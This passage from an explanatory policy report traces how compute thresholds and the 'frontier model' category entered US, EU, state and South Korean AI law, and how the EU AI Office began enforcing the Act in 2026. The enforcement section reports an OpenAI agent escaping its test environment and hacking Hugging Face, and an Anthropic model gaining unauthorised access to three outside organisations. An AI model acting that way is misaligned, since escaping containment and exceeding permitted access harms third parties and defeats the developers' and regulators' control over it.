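| Finnemore and Sikkink | Advocates at home persuade early adopters, while later ones follow other states. | Late adopters act mainly because of campaigns at home. |
| Sabatier | Allies and opponents stay much the same for about a decade. | Major participants often change sides. |
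| Sabatier | Coalitions concede details and keep their core aims unless an outside shock shifts power. | A coalition gives up its central aim without such a shock. |

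## Where did the compute threshold come from?

Unlike Hibbard's limit on speed, the thresholds in current laws apply to the total number of operations, so a developer who uses many chips for a month and one who uses a few chips for a year can reach the same threshold. Such a rule works only if developers and officials can count the operations. By 2018, AI researchers had published ways to do this because they wanted to know how fast training runs were growing.

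### How to count training compute

One way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose a company uses 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so suppose they reach 35 per cent of the rating. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

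25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Ninety days is towards the short end for a leading company. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, assumes runs of two to nine months. At $1.80 per chip per hour, the ninety-day run would cost about $97 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Heim (2024) assumed that price for an H100 in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* and called it optimistic.

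The other method starts from the model. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

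training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta published the same total. Both Llama and the imaginary model above are over the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and under the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order.

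The formula overestimates compute if it counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them on each token. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

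When both methods apply, they usually agree. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", checks them against each other on AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the current boom. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. The hardware method gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP and a direct count gives 4.7 × 10^17. Across the analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That is good enough for a chart of growth over several years, but it is a problem for a legal threshold, because a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below 10^26. Outsiders often have to rely on such estimates because, as Heim notes, companies now publish their totals less often.

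There is also no agreed standard for which operations count, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. The usual estimate covers only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns general knowledge from a very large body of data, and leaves out test runs and the later fine-tuning that adapts the model to particular tasks. The EU uses a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The usual estimate can leave out more computing than it counts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs.

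### From a measurement to a proposed rule

Two months before OpenAI published its analysis, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, wrote about computing power as a subject for policy in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He observed that most policy reports, including the Obama administration's 2016 report, mentioned computing power only as something that had made recent progress possible. He noted that few companies design and make the specialised chips, and concluded that hardware is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a government's reach.

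Hwang had in mind export controls, support for domestic chip-making and technical standards. He proposed no limit on the size of a training run. He warned that hardware might not remain a good point of control, because new methods could let machines learn from fewer examples with less computing. Worries about access to chips might push researchers towards such methods.

Amodei and Hernandez then supplied the measurement. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind unveiled in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. (Growth has since been slower. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024.) They measured the total compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because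 they thought it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Every later compute threshold for models relies on the same judgement. Their advice to governments was more modest, calling for early work on safety and misuse and more money for academic research.

In March 2023, the month of GPT-4 and the pause letter, the Harvard computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for governments to check developers' training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model. A small program inside each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that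 the saved copies came from the recorded run. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not use their uranium for weapons, as a precedent.

Inspectors could use this evidence to work out a model's total training compute and other properties. Governments could then require developers to report large training runs, or to get approval for those most likely to be dangerous. Shavit's example of a detailed rule has an X in place of the number of FLOP. He wrote that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its size, and left the choice of thresholds to future work.

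Shavit also pointed out gaps in the scheme. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware. Hibbard had suggested a cruder version twenty years earlier, in which the chip would have a lock instead of keeping a record. Shavit may well have reached the idea independently, since his review of earlier work starts with Hwang.

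Four months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a number for Shavit's X and proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most capable models. Shavit was one of its 24 authors, who came from organisations including GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several universities and a law firm.

Their appendix on legal definitions gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of two different rules. One is a trigger, above which a regulator could treat any general-purpose model as potentially dangerous. The other is an exemption for models below 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics would know for certain that they had no obligations. The exemption would not by itself put any duty on models above that level. A footnote estimates that this much computing would cost close to $100 million or more.

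The authors made no definite recommendation and found none of their options fully satisfying. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, because developers know before training whether a planned model will cross it, and because a developer who can pay for that much computing can probably also pay the costs of compliance. Its main weakness was that algorithms improve. If the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

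They also noticed a loophole. A developer could publish the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained with compute just under the threshold, and someone else could train it further until the total compute passed the threshold. Lighter duties on publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold might close this loophole.

An alternative was to regulate only models likely to outperform the best model already known to be safe. This standard would keep up with the technology, but a regulator would have to judge whether each new algorithm or dataset made a model riskier, using information that may be highly sensitive and hard to interpret.

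### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the department set its own technical conditions, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

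A threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general one, covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. It was presumably set lower because such models are much smaller than chatbots and the government feared that even a small one could help someone design a pathogen. In April 2024, Heim knew of no public model above the general threshold and one that seemed to be above the biological threshold. The order was therefore aimed mostly at future models.

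Owners of computing clusters had to report too, if the cluster could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 33 days at 35 per cent of full speed.

The order also used 10^26 in its provisions on cloud computing (Federal Register, 2023). American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Secretary decided otherwise, the government would assume a model could do this if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions.

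Biden based the main reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Wilfully refusing to supply that information is a crime, so the duty was binding, unlike the promises of July 2023. But it only required reporting, so a company could train and release a model of any size, with any test results, as long as it told the government.

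In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the bureau's regulations for surveying the industries that supply the armed forces. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's questions, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

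Opponents attacked both the legal basis and the use of computing thresholds. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded the powers Congress had granted, and that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for concrete shortages and production crises. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the thresholds.

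The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had used 10^26 again to define "controlled models" in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

### Where the number came from

The order contains no explanation of why the line is at 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had published the same number more than three months earlier, which could be a sign of borrowing, but two people could also easily have chosen it separately. People who set such limits tend to choose whole powers of ten, and an official who wanted a line just above every existing model in late 2023 had few to choose from. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 would have covered a model already on sale,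 while 10^27 would probably have covered nothing for several years.

*Frontier AI Regulation* also cannot have been the scheme's only source. It left out narrow models, such as those that design toxic molecules, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better. The drafters of the order must have taken the 10^23 threshold for biological data from elsewhere or devised it themselves. Their other advisers included the RAND Corporation, a think tank that contributed recommendations.

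The idea of governing AI through computing power is easier to date than the specific number. Hwang wrote about it more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the idea, though it may explain why officials were looking for such an idea in 2023.

### The case for a crude measure

Supporters defend thresholds as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. They agree that a count of operations does not measure how dangerous a model is.

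Hwang made the broadest argument, that governments can control hardware more easily than data or software. Sastry, Heim and colleagues based a general case for regulation on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of the 19 authors had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a sign of how small the group behind these proposals was.

Heim, who worked at GovAI, made the narrower case for thresholds in April 2024 and later developed it with his colleague Leonie Koessler. He argued that crossing the threshold should trigger an evaluation of the model, and that the results should decide what happens next. Compute can serve as the trigger because a company plans it in advance for an expensive run, while nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as better protection against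 theft.

Heim also thinks a compute threshold is hard to cheat. If the law relied on a benchmark, a standard test of a model's skills, a developer could lower the model's score without making it much less capable. But a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold, while using the same algorithms, will end up with a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous. Cloud companies can also confirm how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

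A third advantage is that a high threshold affects only rich companies, because the cost of a training run rises in proportion to its compute. A run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25. Heim admits that this protection for small developers weakens as chips get cheaper. California and New York later added criteria based on a company's revenue.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer from the autumn of 2024, turned this into an argument against the main alternative, which is to regulate models by their actual risks. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had just vetoed a bill and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and compute when regulators could look at those risks directly. The article argued that someone would have to measure the risks. Without a threshold, every developer of a new model would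 have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly on models that obviously have none, and startups would suffer most. It proposed testing all models above a line placed between the last generation and the next, and raising the line if the tests find nothing dangerous.

### What the count misses

The evidence that compute predicts ability comes from scaling laws, which researchers find by training models of different sizes and plotting the results. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, changes smoothly with compute, but practical skills do not. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues replied that right or wrong is often what matters, as when a self-driving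 car either crashes or does not. Either way, the jumps make it hard to choose a threshold in advance, because nobody can say how much compute will produce a given dangerous skill.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. She concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds in their current form were likely to fail.

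The most concrete reason for her doubt is that training an equally capable model takes less compute over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Models released around the same time can also differ widely in compute. DeepSeek's V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and matched or beat it on many benchmarks.

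*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that developers with little compute have the most reason to use it efficiently. Startups and universities cannot afford more, and US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. Hwang had foreseen this kind of pressure in 2018. Large companies may also use less compute to avoid regulation. Heim's reply that a smaller training run produces a weaker model is true only while the algorithms stay the same.

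In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can gain much of the stronger one's skill in a short training run, and the usual compute estimate counts only that run. The EU's method also counts the compute used to generate artificial data, but it is hard to apply when the data came from another company's model.

Some models also become more capable after training by using more computing when they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it replies, so its performance depends partly on how much computing it uses. A threshold that counts only training compute misses this. Transformer suggested counting other kinds of computing too, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. It conceded that the second option was something of a fudge. That option also brings back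 the tests that thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary for most developers.

How serious these objections are depends on what a government uses the threshold for. A threshold still works reasonably well as an early warning of new dangers, as long as new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer noted that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most. For controlling a dangerous ability after it has appeared, a fixed threshold becomes less effective every year because smaller models catch up. Biden's order used its threshold only for early warning. The objections are more serious for a law that permanently exempts everyone below the threshold.

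### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI counted only three public models above 10^26 in May 2026, two years after Heim found none. It had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Many of the compute figures are estimates, so models close to a threshold may belong on the other side of it.

Growth in the number of models matters most for the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. It would then no longer pick out a few exceptional models, yet a draft bill in Congress in October 2026 uses the same threshold.

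Lawmakers therefore have reason to lower a threshold as better algorithms make smaller models more capable. They also have reason to raise it, because growing budgets push more models over it each year and a rule meant for a few companies reaches many. A fixed number can't address both problems. In comments on a draft report for California's government, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) recommended that a law name a body with the expertise to update the definition, require periodic reviews, and state its purpose clearly enough to guide those reviews. Biden's order had left revisions to the Commerce Secretary, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold.

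## How did "frontier model" become a legal category?

A law with a compute threshold also needs a name for the models above it and a reason to single them out. American lawmakers settled on "frontier model", a phrase hardly anyone applied to AI before 2018. California, New York and Illinois have since defined it by statute. The EU created a similar category under another name, though the first draft of its law did not include one.

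### Two meanings of "frontier"

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, dates the phrase's first appearances in the news to 2018. In March of that year, China's science minister, Wan Gang, promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In April, a computing magazine credited China with leading on frontier research such as deep learning. In these early uses, "frontier" meant only that the work was new and advanced.

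In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues tied the term to danger, defining frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues wrote "could" because they wanted duties to begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They thought that no model then in use had such capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They admitted that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation. They also avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI", which the EU was already using for a wider class of systems.

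Other people used "frontier" to describe how a model compared with its rivals. A footnote in the same paper quotes an earlier definition, which covers models that are close to or above the average of the most capable existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or behaviour. That definition doesn't require a model to be dangerous, so a harmless one can qualify if it is advanced enough.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft chose this relative meaning when they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. Their first definition covered models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this definition excluded every product the four companies were selling. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Forum now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in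 wide use for at least 12 months. A model therefore keeps the label until a better one has been in wide use for a year.

The British government used both meanings within a few months. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. It said the new term described models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Anderljung and two co-authors had used the same words in a blog post for GovAI on 10 July, so officials almost certainly copied them. For the Bletchley summit in November, however, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, whether or not they had dangerous capabilities.

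Biden's October 2023 order used the danger-based meaning to define what it called a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI analysis, reproduces the definition. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model that meets these conditions counts even if safeguards stop users from reaching those abilities.

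The order's three examples of such tasks closely resemble the list of dangerous capabilities in Anderljung and colleagues' paper. Both include helping non-experts to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, and carrying out powerful cyberattacks. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order refers to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order omits the paper's remaining example, mass disinformation. This shared phrase is better evidence than the shared number that the paper, or a text with the same wording, reached the White House.

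### Who benefits from the word

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked for the source. The first proper definition he could find was in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. He was right that there was little evidence OpenAI had invented the term, and the uses from 2018 weaken the claim further. But eight of the paper's 24 authors listed posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere, and Shavit had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI.

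Other critics disliked the metaphor itself. The subtitle of Gina Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects the word to American land grabs and gold rushes, when people treated territory as unclaimed and therefore open to exploitation. On this view, the word makes AI companies look like explorers whom officials should not hold back.

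Another complaint, made by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, is that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from biased systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, add that the grand language of 2023 led mostly to voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes, far too little for the problem governments claimed to face.

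Defenders of the term reply that some word is needed for the few most advanced models at any given time. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends "frontier AI" but warns that AI governance should cover more than those models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead about such systems, as long as it stays close to what people can reasonably foresee. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Virginia legislator Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues for keeping laws on catastrophic risk separate from those on discrimination and surveillance, which apply to how people use a system rather than how developers build it.

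The complaint about distraction is weak in the EU's case, because the AI Act has rules for hiring and policing as well as for the largest models. The complaint about influence is stronger. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned of regulatory capture, in which officials rely so heavily on companies' expertise that they start to favour the companies. They recommended seeking detailed advice from universities and civil society before putting any of their proposals into practice. The Forum's first definition shows why independent advice mattered, since companies that define the frontier can exclude themselves from it. Once a legislature writes the definition, though, the label brings legal duties as well as prestige.

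### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by use. It treated a program that screened job applications as high-risk, but not one that filtered spam. A model such as GPT-3 could do both, so it had no single purpose and fell outside the scheme until someone built a product with it.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned to close this gap. In August 2021 it responded to the Commission's consultation by asking for rules on systems with many possible uses. Its staff then met officials, proposed a legal definition of general-purpose AI and published a newsletter on the Act that many people in Brussels read. Large American companies lobbied against such rules, arguing that duties should fall on the businesses that put a model to a risky use. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk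 system, as *Time* revealed the following year.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took up the subject in November 2021 under Slovenia's presidency. The Slovenian text explicitly exempted general-purpose systems, the opposite of what the institute wanted. France, which held the presidency next, reversed this in the spring of 2022. The Council's final text of 6 December 2022 applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. The Commission would adapt the details later, and providers could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The order of events fits the view that the institute helped raise the issue, but governments took a year to accept any version of what it wanted.

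ChatGPT came out six days before the Council adopted this text, too late to have inspired it, but it did influence the European Parliament, which voted on its own version in June 2023. That version would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register the model in an EU database. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Parliament set no compute threshold, so providers of small foundation models would have had the same basic duties as providers of large ones.

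In the autumn, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated a final text and began to discuss a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models. At a meeting on 10 November, French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Each wanted to protect national companies. France had Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

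The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after three days of talks. All providers of general-purpose models would have basic documentation and copyright duties. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" would have safety duties, and the law would presume that risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The resisting governments won a narrow scope and an important role for codes of practice, and the Parliament kept its binding rules.

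Biden's order was less than six weeks old when EU negotiators agreed on a threshold one-tenth of the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order's threshold as a benchmark for the negotiators. Its author, Laura Caroli, knows this first-hand because she took part in the negotiations as an aide to a lead member of the Parliament. The paper doesn't explain why they chose a tenth. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was above the European threshold, while everything that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released was below it. That would have suited both sides, though no official explanation mentions it.

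### Article 51 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls its equivalent category a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and never uses the word "frontier". Article 51 defines the category through "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This wording is very close to the Bletchley definition.

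A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is well behind the best. A model below that threshold can still qualify if tests and benchmarks show high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

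When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission weighs the seven factors in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, business reach and the number of registered end users. The figure of 10,000 business users appears only under business reach, as a sign of a large effect on the EU market, and the Commission still has to decide. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) wrongly treats this figure as a trigger for the strict duties, just like 10^25 FLOP.

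The EU includes any model that crosses its threshold, but it can also include models below it. The interim test in Biden's order covered only models that crossed 10^26, and it covered all of them. Critics still find a compute threshold too crude. Aspen Digital reports the objection that misinformation, bias and privacy violations come from models of every size. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

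Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act describes these extra duties only in broad terms, so the Commission published two documents in July 2025 to fill in the details.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the AI Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

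The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July, sets out the duties. Independent experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models, who promise to write a safety framework, test their models and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

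The code requires signatories to always examine four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had given nearly the same four examples of dangerous capabilities two years earlier. By 2025 the list was so common among specialists that the similarity is weaker evidence of copying than the order's wording is.

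Outside testing was the most disputed point. The industry argued that requiring it went beyond the Act, while Bengio said companies should not "grade their own homework". According to CSIS, the final code requires outside evaluators but lets a company skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find qualified experts.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties behind it either way. A company that does not sign must prove its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code was legally uncertain and went beyond the Act.

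### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

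The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, who represents some of the providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. More than 30 companies had received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency, and companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

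Two incidents that summer made the questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

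In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

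It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company whose agent escaped during testing could therefore argue that the model was not yet a regulated product. The opposing argument is that safety duties would achieve little if they began only at release, because a model may already have done damage by then.

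In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports these questions alongside an open letter from three campaign groups. The groups want the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. They also want it to be able to check companies' own figures, including those for training compute. As of late November the Commission was still collecting information.

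### The definitions side by side

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Rijo explains. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the tests in the California, New York and Illinois laws "materially identical".

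According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, these laws all define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament's text of June 2023 used almost the same words, including "distinctive" where most people would write "distinct". EU negotiators dropped that definition from the final Act, but American legislators evidently took it up, directly or through some other text. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model to the United States and thinks that the rules developed in parallel, with many of the same experts and companies involved. That seems right for the overall design, but not for this definition.

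South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-performance" AI systems. The legislature left the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria for how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order, though it has promised a grace period of at least a year.

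| Law | Category | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Dual-use foundation model | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for mainly biological data | None under the interim test | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | European Commission |
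| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier model, frontier developer | More than 10^26, including later modifications | Strictest duties need revenue above $500 million | State legislature |
| South Korea | High-performance AI system | At least 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious risk | Government, by decree |

California had considered a more flexible definition in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May of that year covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Because a model had to meet only one of these tests, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute as algorithms improved. In the final version, models also had to cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains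 that this requirement narrowed the definition, because some very large models would have fallen below the cost threshold as computing became cheaper.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a LawAI survey of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, describes how a fixed threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, the US government had to raise its export limit for high-performance computers six times as ordinary machines caught up. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definition of a frontier model every year, but only the legislature can make them.

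A paper from another Washington think tank questions whether lawmakers should define models at all (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers now combine several models with other software, so no single model accounts for everything the product can do. The states' revenue test moves partway towards regulating companies rather than models, but a company's duties still begin only when it trains a model above the compute threshold.

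### One model under every law

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how much the choice of definition matters.

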